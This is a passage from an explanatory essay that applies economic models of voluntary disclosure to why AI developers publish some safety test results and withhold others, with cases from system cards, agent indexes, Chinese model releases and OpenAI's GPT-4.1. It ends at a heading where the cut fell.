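# Why AI developers publish only some of their safety results: untested models, disclosure costs and trusting buyers

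## Why sellers are expected to reveal everything, and what AI developers reveal

AI safety disclosure is the practice of AI developers publishing what they found when they tested their models for harm. The tests examine, for example, how often a model gives dangerous answers, whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, and how well it breaks into computer systems. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, also called a model card, which describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Some developers publish long, detailed cards, while others sell models without publishing any safety results. A company may also publish results for one model but not for another.

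Economists have studied the same choice in other markets since the late 1970s. Their central result is that a seller who can prove a product's quality will reveal it even when it is mediocre, because buyers take silence as a sign of something worse. They call this chain of inference unraveling. Not all AI developers behave this way, and the theory gives three main reasons a seller might stay silent: buyers may not know whether the seller has anything to reveal, disclosure may be costly, and buyers may not treat silence as a bad sign.

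### Apples in a box

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, credit the unraveling result to a 1978 paper by Viscusi, a 1980 paper by Grossman and Hart, and two 1981 papers that gave the argument its usual form. The first of the 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalises what he and Hart had found in a study of takeover bids. Grossman considers whether sellers, who are already forbidden to lie by fraud laws, should also be legally required to disclose. The case for requiring disclosure is that a seller with a bad product can otherwise say nothing and let buyers assume it is average.

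Grossman's answer uses the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that it holds between zero and 100, and they know that the seller has counted them. He may not lie, but he may leave the box unlabelled or write something true but vague. If he writes "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller anticipates this, and the best he can do is state the true number. If the argument holds, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

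Full disclosure is not very surprising when many sellers compete, because those with good products will want to stand apart from the rest. Grossman was more interested in the seller with no competitors, because buyers know least about new products and a new product often comes from a single firm. He found that a monopolist has to disclose too. Buyers can work out what silence means by considering what a seller with a better product would have done, even if they have no experience of which sellers stay silent. So the fact that few companies lead in AI and their products are new is not in itself a reason for unraveling to fail.

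Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, and his commission rises with the quantity the buyer purchases. Because he could always report everything, whatever he chooses to report must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full truth would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives makes estimates that match the true quality on average across all the products that might turn up. If the estimates are never too low and are right on average, they can't be too high either. The salesman therefore hides nothing that would change the purchase. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

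If the buyer decided in advance to ignore everything the salesman said, the salesman would have no reason to say anything informative, and neither could do better by changing only their own behavior. Milgrom rules out this exception by assumption, as unnatural, because a buyer who actually had precise evidence would use it.

### One developer and one score

The same argument applies to AI developers. Suppose a developer has tested a model and knows its safety score, a number equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, where 100 is the safest. The developer can publish the true score or stay silent. Buyers pay for the safety they expect, so a developer that publishes a score of 70 earns 70.

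If buyers infer nothing from a developer's silence, they value a model with no published score at the average of all scores, 50, so every developer with a score above 50 does better by publishing. That leaves only scores from 0 to 50 unpublished, and once buyers understand this, they pay 25 for a model with no published score. A developer with a score of 40, who did better by staying silent when buyers assumed 50, now gains by publishing, as does every other developer with a score between 25 and 50. The amount buyers pay then falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after ten rounds it is about 0.05. In the end, every developer with a score above 0 gains by publishing, and a developer with a score of exactly 0 is indifferent.

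The rounds are steps of reasoning that buyers and developers can work through before anyone publishes. The same argument can be made more compactly with a disclosure threshold, *t*. If developers publish scores above *t* and stay silent about scores below it, the silent scores lie between 0 and *t*, and buyers value silence at their average, *t*/2. But a developer with a score between *t*/2 and *t* would then earn more by publishing, so the threshold can only be *t* = 0.

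The result holds even if scores are not evenly spread. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, prove it for any continuous distribution over a range. If sellers disclose whenever their value exceeds the price paid to silent sellers, that price must equal the average of all values at or below it. But the average of values spread out below a ceiling is always lower than the ceiling, so no price above the lowest value can last. The result also holds wherever disclosure starts. In Smith's classroom example, grades run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 show theirs. A hidden grade then suggests 2.9, which gives everyone above 2.9 a reason to show theirs. Once they do, a hidden grade suggests 2.45, and the process continues toward 2.0.

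### What has to be true for silence to unravel

Four conditions do the work in the 0-to-100 model:

- Buyers know that the developer has a result.
- Publishing is free.
- Buyers can check a published result, so that a developer can hide a score but cannot invent one.
- Buyers care about safety and draw the inference from silence.

Each of the three explanations drops one of these assumptions. Dye's 1985 model drops the first. If some developers never ran the test, a developer with a bad score can stay silent and pass for one of them. Verrecchia's 1983 model drops the second, so a developer publishes only when the gain exceeds the cost. The fourth fails in two ways that are easy to confuse. A naive buyer values a product as if the developer's silence carried no information, while an indifferent buyer may interpret the silence correctly and buy anyway because safety hardly affects the decision.

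Milgrom had already noticed that the first condition is a strong one. He wrote that, in effect, the buyer in his model can verify a salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. He suggested a model in which the buyer cannot tell how many pieces of data the salesman holds, and left it for others to work out. Smith offers a rule of thumb for choosing between Dye's model and Verrecchia's. When managers clearly have the information, as with the earnings of a company's separate divisions, the cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for their silence. When disclosure costs little and outsiders cannot tell whether a verifiable result exists yet, as with some clinical trials, Dye's model may fit better. One has to decide case by case which of these situations an AI test resembles.

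Two other assumptions are less obvious. The first is that seller and buyers interpret the information in the same way, as Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter point out in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*. This may not hold in AI, where a high score on a hacking test is a warning to one reader and a selling point to another. The second is that quality can be reduced to one number. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports as many of the most favourable items as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest item reported. A system card with dozens of test results, whose readers have time for only a few, is perhaps closer to this case than to the box of apples.

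### Can anyone check an AI safety result?

The third condition, checkability, holds in all three explanations, so comparing them means assuming that what AI developers publish is true. How safe is that assumption?

In Grossman's examples, a buyer can easily verify a diamond's weight after the sale, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, mainly because that claim is too vague to test. For qualities that a seller cannot prove, Grossman's remedy is a warranty, in which the seller promises to pay if the product fails. AI safety results range just as widely in how easily outsiders can verify them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a 35-challenge subset of Cybench, a hacking benchmark, on the first attempt. An outsider with the benchmark and access to the model could in principle try to repeat that result, but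 could not repeat Anthropic's tests on "helpful-only" variants, versions of a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, unless Anthropic supplied those variants. Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not automate AI research rested partly on the judgement of one of its officers, who drew on conversations with staff and day-to-day use.

These details come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, collects evidence on nine AI companies and a panel of seven outside experts grades them. The Institute says it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. Even accurate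 results can describe a slightly different version of a model from the final one. Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests, though it disclosed and described the changes.

On this evidence, the condition holds in a weak form. It seems reasonable to assume that a large developer will not publish a number it knows to be false, but much less reasonable to assume that readers can tell how hard the developer tried to elicit the model's worst behavior. A weak test can produce a reassuring score even if the developer reports it truthfully.

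A search found very little work that applies unraveling directly to AI developers. The closest is *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release a model that has passed its developer's safety threshold but can still help attackers as well as defenders. It draws on the economics of disclosing software flaws, where the classic problem is when to publish a fix, since publishing protects users who install it but also alerts attackers. The paper argues that this problem matters less once AI makes flaws easy to find, because attackers will find them anyway, and that the defender's remaining advantage is to have the newest model first. Whether a developer will publish a bad test score is a separate question, and applying Grossman, Dye or Verrecchia to it means using models built for shops and stock markets.

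### What the leading developers publish

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 is a good example of a full one. To judge whether the model could help with biological weapons, OpenAI used 350 virology questions that the group SecureBio had kept private, 108 short-answer questions on laboratory protocols, with answers from 19 PhD scientists for comparison, and three questions on each of 52 expert-written protocols. It also included outside evaluations by SecureBio and CAISI, a US government testing body. For hacking, it tested the model on 15 simulated computer networks, among other tests. OpenAI described which versions of the model it tested and what tools the model had. It rated the model "High" but below "Critical" in both areas under its own safety framework, and gave its reasons.

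The Future of Life Institute compared such documents for the nine companies' flagship models, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. On two of the most serious risks, its record comes down to this:

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Needs strengthened safeguards; below the threshold for novel weapons | Roughly level with the previous model |
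| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | High, below Critical |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the alert threshold | Above the alert threshold, below the critical level |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Moderate |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Test scores, no risk level assigned | Test scores, no risk level assigned |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details of any evaluation | One benchmark score, not offered as a risk assessment |
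| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

The disclosures in the top half of the table look a little like unraveling. Meta did not have to reveal that its model, without safeguards, meets the company's own definition of high risk for chemical and biological weapons, nor did Google have to reveal that Gemini had crossed an alert threshold. Sellers who publish only flattering results would have left these out. But pressure from buyers is only one possible cause. Several of these companies have signed public commitments on safety testing, and some US states have passed laws that require summaries of risk assessments, so by 2026 part of this publishing was no longer voluntary.

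The 0-to-100 model fits developers in the bottom half badly. The Institute's reviewers found that Alibaba's model, Qwen, did better than expected on public safety benchmarks, which outsiders run, while DeepSeek's and Mistral's models did markedly worse than other companies'. Alibaba was also more open than its Chinese peers about its model's tendencies to misbehave. In the 0-to-100 model, such a developer gains by publishing whatever separates it from the other silent firms, but Alibaba published nothing on weapons and hacking. The benchmarks measure qualities such as refusals and robustness, so they don't show how Qwen would have scored on a virology test, and perhaps Alibaba had no such score. Still, the benchmark results make it harder to believe that every silent developer is the worst.

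Z.ai's one hacking result shows the problem with assuming that everyone interprets the evidence the same way. Its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI system can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai published the score in a technical report on the model's capabilities, while Anthropic ran the same test on Opus 4.7 as part of a risk assessment.

The top companies have gaps too. According to the Institute, none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model in question. Such a trial is a controlled experiment that measures how much an AI model adds to people's ability to do harm, and one reviewer considered the omission serious. OpenAI disclosed that external testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A company that publishes a system card for one model may also release the next without one.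 *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card and that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results.

### Agents, where silence is the norm

AI developers disclose much more about their models than they or other companies disclose about the products built on those models. AI agents, for example, are systems that carry out tasks for users with some independence, such as browsing websites, filling in forms, running code or updating a firm's customer records. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each agent, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. The companies sent substantive comments on only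 four of the 30 agents.

The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and could document third-party testing for just three. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge press release from February 2026, reports that 13 of the agents operate at what the team calls frontier levels of autonomy, and that developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of those. The agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that also build the underlying models.

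Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish cards for many of those models. The researchers argue that much of what makes an agent safe or unsafe comes from its planning, memory, tools and permissions, which no test of the bare model covers. If they are right, a buyer learns rather little about an agent from its model's card, though a company that builds an agent on Claude might feel that Anthropic has already done the testing.

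Staufer and colleagues suspect a mild form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general safety principles but hold back the evidence. They contrast this with the companies' greater openness about capabilities. That contrast is real but smaller than it sounds, because only nine of the 30 agents come with published capability benchmarks, so most of these companies publish few test results of any kind.

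So much silence is consistent with unraveling only if the silent agents are all at the very bottom of the scale. That is impossible for 25 developers out of 30 if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but possible if scores bunch at the bottom, for example because most companies have done next to no safety work on their agents. Nothing in the Index rules this out. The Index does show how little an outsider can infer from an empty entry. Its researchers wrote "None" where they could confirm that something did not exist and "None found" where they had only failed to find it. A buyer who has only public documents can usually conclude no more than "None found".

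Two of their case studies show the difference. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, had an outside firm, PacketLabs, try to break into its Breeze agents, but published neither the method nor the results. Its customers know that a result exists, though it concerns only security against intruders, which is one part of safety. For Comet, Perplexity's web browser that acts for its user with very little supervision, the researchers found no safety evaluation, third-party test or benchmark score, although Perplexity has published research on one kind of attack that affects such browsers. Customers cannot tell whether Perplexity tested Comet and disliked the results or never ran the tests.

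## Chinese developers' 857 releases: silence that may mean no test was run

Buyers of most Chinese AI models are in the same position as Comet's customers. On 8 October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of the safety results that nine leading Chinese developers had made public. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released 857 models between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published result to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models had a result available by the day of launch.

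SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the 857 releases. For another ten, the developer made a safety claim without giving figures, and for three more, the only mention of safety was in press or investor accounts.

*Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab, explains how SemiAnalysis counted safety results. SemiAnalysis included only specific published results on harmful answers, ways around a model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities that it could tie to a particular version of a model. It did not count a company's general assurance that it tests its models. Both articles add that the developers may have run tests in private.

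The strict rule probably makes the total look worse. The nine companies released about 95 models each in under six years, or roughly one every three weeks. Many of these were presumably smaller or updated versions of another model, and a result published for the main version would not have counted for the others. But the share of models with no published result was only slightly lower among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are advancing fastest. Antipov puts it at 93%.

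If buyers knew that all these models had scores, unraveling would leave only the lowest scores unpublished. It's hard to believe that 95% of Chinese releases share the lowest score. Dye's model can explain widespread silence without assuming that they do.

### How a bad score hides among missing ones

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold news, such as a forecast of the year's profits, whose release would move their company's share price without changing its future earnings. By the unraveling argument, managers should release such news because doing so wouldn't harm the business. Dye offered two theories of why they don't, and later economists built on the one in which shareholders don't know whether the manager has any news. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended this theory in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment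 of Managers*. When managers say nothing, investors are unsure whether they have no news or are hiding bad news, so managers can disclose some results and withhold others.

We can add the same idea to the model with scores from 0 to 100 by assuming that a developer tests its AI model with probability *p*. Buyers know *p*, but not whether the developer tested this particular model. A developer that did not run the test cannot prove it, because one with a terrible score could make the same claim. Untested models are as safe on average as tested ones, so a buyer who knew that a model was untested would pay 50.

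Suppose there are 1,000 models and developers have tested half of them. If buyers initially value a silent model at 50, developers with scores above 50 publish. About 250 models with lower scores stay silent, along with the 500 that have no score. The hidden scores average 25, so the 750 silent models are worth 41.7 on average. Once buyers realize this, developers with scores between 41.7 and 50 gain by publishing, just as they did when everyone had a score. This time, though, the value of a silent model only falls to 41.4 in the next round and then stays there.

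In the original model, the value of silence halved in every round and approached zero. Here, the 500 untested AI models, worth 50 each on average, keep it above zero. If a developer stays silent about a score of 5, its AI model can be mistaken for an untested one and valued at 41.4.

Developers that never tested also earn 41.4, although their models are worth 50 on average. Developers that hide their scores gain exactly what these developers lose. As Smith points out, buyers pay the right price on average, but they cannot tell which of the models without published scores are the bad ones.

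To find the threshold for any *p*, note that a developer whose score is exactly *t* must earn the same whether it publishes or not. So *t* has to equal the average quality of silent models. Among all models, a share 1 − *p* is untested and averages 50. A further share *pt*/100 has a hidden score, and these average *t*/2. Setting *t* equal to the average of the two groups, weighted by their size, gives

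*t* × (1 − *p* + *pt*/100) = 50 × (1 − *p*) + *pt*²/200

The solution to this quadratic equation is *t* = 100*s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*. The share of all models with a published result is then 1 − *s*, and the share without one is *s*. The chance that a model without one is untested is also *s*.

| Share of models tested (*p*) | Threshold (*t*) | Models with a published result | Models with a hidden result | Chance that a silent model is untested |
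|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.7 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 95% |
| 50% | 41.4 | 29.3% | 20.7% | 71% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 32% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 10% |

As testing becomes universal, the threshold falls to zero and unraveling slowly returns. Even when developers test 99% of their models, 9% of all models have a hidden result. Hiding peaks at 25% of all models, when developers test three quarters of them. It is less common at lower testing rates because developers have fewer bad results to hide, and at higher rates because there are fewer untested models to hide them among.

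However rare testing is, the threshold never reaches the average score of 50. Smith proves this by noting that the value of silence is a weighted average of 50, for the untested models, and something lower, for the models with hidden scores, so it must be below 50. Every developer with an above-average score therefore publishes it. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, build on a related result, which they credit to Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer and call the minimum principle. Silence is worth less at the equilibrium threshold, where developers publish whenever it benefits them, than it would be at any other. With half the models tested, for example, a threshold of 30 would make silence worth 41.9 and a threshold of 50 would make it worth 41.7, both slightly more than the equilibrium value of 41.4.

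### Working back from 3.6%

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the share of models tested from the share of results published. If developers published results for 3.6% of releases, *p* is about 7%, or roughly 61 tested releases out of 857. Developers published results for 31 of these and withheld the other 30, about half, because the threshold is 49. They never tested the remaining 796 releases.

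SemiAnalysis made no such estimate, and the 7% figure depends on how scores are spread. When testing is rare, the threshold for publishing sits just under the average score, so developers publish roughly the results that are above average. If scores are evenly spread, that is about half of them, which gives the 7%. But if most models scored badly and a few excellent ones pulled the average up, only one result in five might be above it. The 31 published results could then imply as many as 155 tested releases, or 18% of the total, which would still leave more than four in five untested.

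If the 7% figure is roughly right, buyers learn very little from silence. A buyer who reasons perfectly concludes that a silent Chinese model is 96% likely to be untested and values it at 49, while a naive buyer values it at 50. Those values are too close to distinguish the two buyers by what they pay. So when testing is this rare, finding that buyers don't pay less for silent models is weak evidence that they are naive.

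There is another problem with reading 7% as the share of models that developers tested. Smith notes that the "uninformed" managers in Dye's model could equally be managers who don't care about the share price, or who have information but cannot prove it. The algebra is the same in all three cases. Some of the 796 supposedly untested releases may therefore have test results that the developer saw no reason to publish. A company that lets anyone download its model for free might well see no reason to publish them, since it isn't charging for safety or anything else. Strictly, 7% is the share of releases for which the developer had a result, could prove it and wanted buyers to think well of the model.

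In Dye's model, Chinese developers would not publish less simply because their AI models were less safe, provided that buyers already knew this. Smith shows that when quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, neither its average nor its spread affects how often sellers disclose. The same is true of evenly spread scores. If buyers expect every AI model from a group of developers to score between 0 and 60, they judge silence against that range, and a developer with a score of 40 publishes because 40 is good for that group. In Dye's model, one group of developers can publish less often than another only if it has results less often.

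The publication rate can't show whether this explanation is right, because every possible rate corresponds to some value of *p*. If it is, the published scores should all be above the threshold, which would be a better test, but a count of results doesn't include the scores. Even in finance, where economists have studied these models for decades, the prediction often fails. Smith cites an analysis of company forecasts which found that managers publish bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain. He suggests that some managers want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue if they keep quiet. The remaining option is to find out directly how often Chinese developers test, which seems to depend on what they are testing for.

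### Content tests, which the government requires

Chinese developers almost certainly test the content produced by far more than 7% of their models. Chinese rules require companies to assess what a public AI service produces before they launch it, and political content is a central concern. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* explains that controlling this content is difficult because a language model's output is unpredictable and the internet text it learns from includes passages that disparage the Communist Party. ChinaTalk nevertheless judges that developers have restricted what their leading models will say without badly damaging the models' ability to answer open-ended questions. They probably could not have done that without a lot of testing.

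Not every release is assessed, because the requirement concerns services for the public, and a company can put a model online for other developers to download without running a chatbot on it. But if developers had tested 90% of the 857 releases and buyers knew it, then by the formula they would have published results for about 586. If they had tested only half, they would have published results for about 251. SemiAnalysis found results for 31, under a rule that covers harmful answers and refusals and so seems broad enough to include content test results.

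Perhaps buyers, especially foreign ones, don't know about the rules, but that would explain only part of the silence. Buyers who believed that developers test only 7% of models would value a model with no published result at 49. A developer with a score above 49 would still gain by publishing. If developers had tested 90% of their models, just over half of the tested models would have scores that high, and developers would publish about 393 results. So for content tests, doubt about whether a result exists cannot be the main reason for the silence.

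A simpler reason may be that buyers already know most of what they would learn from a published score. A service that is legally on the market has presumably passed its assessment. If the pass mark were 90 out of 100, a silent developer's score would have to be at least 90, and publishing even a perfect score would raise what buyers pay by at most 10 points' worth. A small cost of publishing, or a little indifference among buyers, would then be enough to keep every developer silent. A high score also won't appeal to every buyer. A foreign company may prefer a model that does not reliably avoid Chinese political topics.

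Chinese authorities also examine AI services, and some of them publish their findings without naming anyone. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 announcement by the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau. Local police had found problems that year with how more than 60% of the companies they inspected obtained, labelled or used training data. More than 200 AI services had also failed to implement a compulsory cybersecurity scheme. The bureau did not name the companies or say how many the police had inspected. CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, has likewise published safety test results without saying which models they belong to.

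When the results are anonymous, companies decide whether to disclose their own. A company with a clean inspection can announce it, while one with a bad inspection can stay silent and hope its customers assume it was never inspected. How well this works depends on how many companies the police inspected. Suppose that 60% of all AI companies have a training-data problem and that every company with a clean inspection announces it. If the police inspected every company, all the silent ones have a problem. If they inspected half, a silent company has a 75% chance of having a problem. If they inspected a tenth, the chance is 62.5%, barely above the 60% for a company picked at random. The bureau would have put much more pressure on the silent companies by publishing the names of those inspected, even without the findings.

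Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that in July 2026 Chinese authorities had begun to build an AI safety benchmark covering risks such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). If buyers learn that every major model has taken the test, they will no longer believe that a silent developer's model is untested for those risks.

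### Weapons and hacking tests, which nobody requires

Dye's model fits the silence about dangerous capabilities better. According to Antipov, Chinese regulation mainly covers applications, content and the behavior of AI agents, and developers of the most advanced models do not yet have to test them for dangerous capabilities. A buyer therefore cannot conclude from the rules that a weapons or hacking test took place. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that self-improving systems could develop beyond human control. But it calls promoting innovation its first priority, and Antipov notes that it sets no compulsory thresholds for the most powerful models.

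Buyers also can't assume that developers routinely run such tests. Antipov reports that among the nine documents available by launch, only three covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of this kind. Only four of the nine covered behavioral safety. Applying the formula to the three cyberattack or biological threat results out of 857 releases gives about six tested releases, with three results hidden. These numbers are too small to take literally and exclude anything published after launch, but it seems quite likely that most Chinese models were never tested for these abilities.

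Serious tests are expensive, which also suggests that a developer that reports no results may not have run any. A company that releases a model every three weeks is unlikely to test each one as elaborately as OpenAI tested GPT-5.5. A developer can, however, automatically ask each new model a fixed list of content questions at little cost.

Dye's theory fits only in part, because it assumes everyone agrees that a high score is good, which is not true of hacking tests. A developer can publish a result like Z.ai's for GLM-5 without regarding it as a risk assessment. Dye also limited his theory to news whose release doesn't affect future earnings. Evidence that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon might bring in regulators or drive away customers, so publishing it may carry a cost of its own. The same possibility arises with Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

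Dye's least realistic assumption seems to be that testing happens by chance. His managers either receive news or they don't, while an AI developer decides whether to run a test and may decide against it because it fears the result. OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card raises the question of whether that happened. Treating *p* as chance does little harm if the developer of a Chinese model never considered a biology test, but if it considered one and decided against it, Dye's model omits the most important decision.

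### Late results and outside testers

The timing of the published results offers a little more evidence. Antipov counts nine that were available by launch and 16 that came out afterwards, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349.

In the simple version of Dye's model, a developer should publish late only when the result is new, because it would publish a good score immediately and never publish a bad one. So the late results may mean that developers often test after launch and had no results to withhold on launch day. They may also mean that silence became less valuable over time. Suppose buyers think that developers have tested 10% of models by launch and 50% a year later. The value of silence falls from 48.7 to 41.4 over the year, so a developer with a score of 45 does better by staying silent at launch but by publishing a year later.

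Guttman and colleagues study timing in a model where a manager may learn either of two results in either of two periods and can publish one, both or neither. Suppose an AI developer in this position publishes a content score at launch and says nothing about hacking, then or later. Buyers have to guess whether a hacking score exists. They think worse of the missing score as time passes, because the developer has had longer to run the test.

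Guttman and colleagues' main result is that buyers think more highly of a developer that publishes its one score late than of a developer that published the same score early. When the score comes late, buyers can rule out some possibilities about the other score. If the developer had already known a reasonably good hacking score at launch, it would have published that instead of staying silent. Any hacking score it could still be hiding is therefore worse on average, which lowers buyers' opinion of it. But there are also fewer ways it could be hiding one, so it is more likely that no hacking score exists, which raises their opinion. Guttman and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger.

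We can't conclude from the theory that Chinese developers delay their results for this reason. It doesn't account for products going out of date, and most buyers will have moved on to a newer model by the time a result arrives 349 days late. But the theory does show that a late result is not in itself a sign that the developer had something to hide.

Buyers may also find out whether a test was run. A large customer, for instance, can ask the developer privately or hire a former employee. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) adds this possibility to Dye's model by giving each investor some chance of knowing whether the firm has received information. As that chance rises, the threshold for disclosure falls, so firms disclose worse results.

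In that model, investors bid for the firm in a sealed auction. As their chance of being informed increases, the expected price first falls, then rises again once that chance is high. The paper attributes this to the winner's curse, the tendency for the winning bidder to be someone who overestimated what is for sale. An uninformed bidder has to worry about winning mainly when better-informed bidders have seen a reason to hold back. Developers don't sell AI models by auction, so this result may not apply to them, but it suggests that a seller could prefer a market in which nobody knows whether it ran the test to one in which a few people do.

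Outsiders can also run their own tests. Jung and Kwon considered what happens when investors learn bad news independently. If managers then release information showing things are not as bad as investors fear, investors can tell that the managers had been withholding it.

The same thing can happen with AI scores. Suppose developers test half their models, so that buyers pay 41.4 for a model with no published score, and a developer has kept a score of 30 to itself. An outside laboratory then shows that the model's true score is between 0 and 40. Buyers would now pay 20 for the model if they knew its developer had never tested it, but only 16.6 if the developer is silent and they don't know whether it ran a test. The developer therefore gains by publishing its 30. If it stays silent, buyers can infer that it has either no score or one below 16.6.

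DeepSeek is roughly in this position, with poor results on the public safety benchmarks and nothing published on V4's weapons or hacking risks. Under Dye's model, that silence would suggest that DeepSeek ran no weapons or hacking tests or got very poor results. The inference is loose, because an AI model could do badly on the public benchmarks without being much help to a weapon-maker. If DeepSeek had responded with its own score, that evidence would have been ambiguous too, because a developer, unlike the managers in Jung and Kwon's model, can run a test after the bad news arrives. Outsiders would need the test's date to tell whether DeepSeek had been withholding the result.

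## OpenAI's GPT-4.1: when the developer chooses whether to test

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only for software developers building it into their own products. It published many results from tests of the model's abilities. For instance, paid graders preferred websites coded by GPT-4.1 to those coded by an older model, GPT-4o, 80% of the time. But OpenAI published no system card. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), company spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", meaning roughly that it was not among the most advanced.

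Amdo explained why OpenAI would not publish a system card but did not say whether it had tested the model for safety, so customers had to guess. One customer, Reece (2025), called the missing card "a little concerning" and said he valued the transparency of system cards even if they gave an imperfect picture.

A month later, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and gave a fuller explanation. The company argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with AI and did not need the same reporting as more capable models, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the safety considerations were substantial but different from those for a frontier model. TechCrunch also reported that OpenAI had opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a website for its internal test scores, and promised to publish such scores more often.

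VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports mixed safety scores for GPT-4.1. The model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). OpenAI's o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini scored higher. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts collected from people, and 0.71 on a test of whether it follows system instructions over conflicting user instructions.

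A company that published only good results would have left out the 0.23 score. But the reports don't include test dates, so OpenAI may have had the scores in April and withheld them, or it may have sold the model for a month before running the tests.

By 2026, OpenAI published long system cards for its flagship models, such as GPT-5.5. Its *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as a frontier model. The reasoning OpenAI gave in 2025 therefore matters most for its lesser models, and OpenAI decides which models those are.

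### Why "we never tested it" may not be believable

In Dye's model, whether a developer tests is a matter of chance, but OpenAI could have run whatever safety tests it liked on GPT-4.1. Buyers therefore have to ask whether a developer would ever choose not to test.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, consider a seller who can test for free without buyers knowing. Suppose buyers assume that a silent developer hasn't tested its model, and pay the average of 50. A developer that tests can then publish a score above 50 and earn more, or hide a lower score and still earn 50. Testing can't hurt, so every developer does it. Once buyers realize this, they stop assuming that a silent developer hasn't tested, and unraveling starts again.

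Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, finds something similar in a more recent model, where a sender learns in secret and has a limited ability to misreport its findings. The receiver is as skeptical as possible and ends up learning everything the sender discovered. But the sender chooses how much to find out, which may be very little if learning is expensive.

A law requiring developers to publish every result they have can discourage them from testing. If a developer obeys the law and publishes nothing, it must not have tested, so buyers have no reason to suspect a hidden bad score and will pay 50. A developer that tests must publish bad scores as well as good ones, so on average it also earns 50. It gains nothing by testing, so even a small cost is enough to deter it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a drug company that limits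 its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

### What happens when tests cost money

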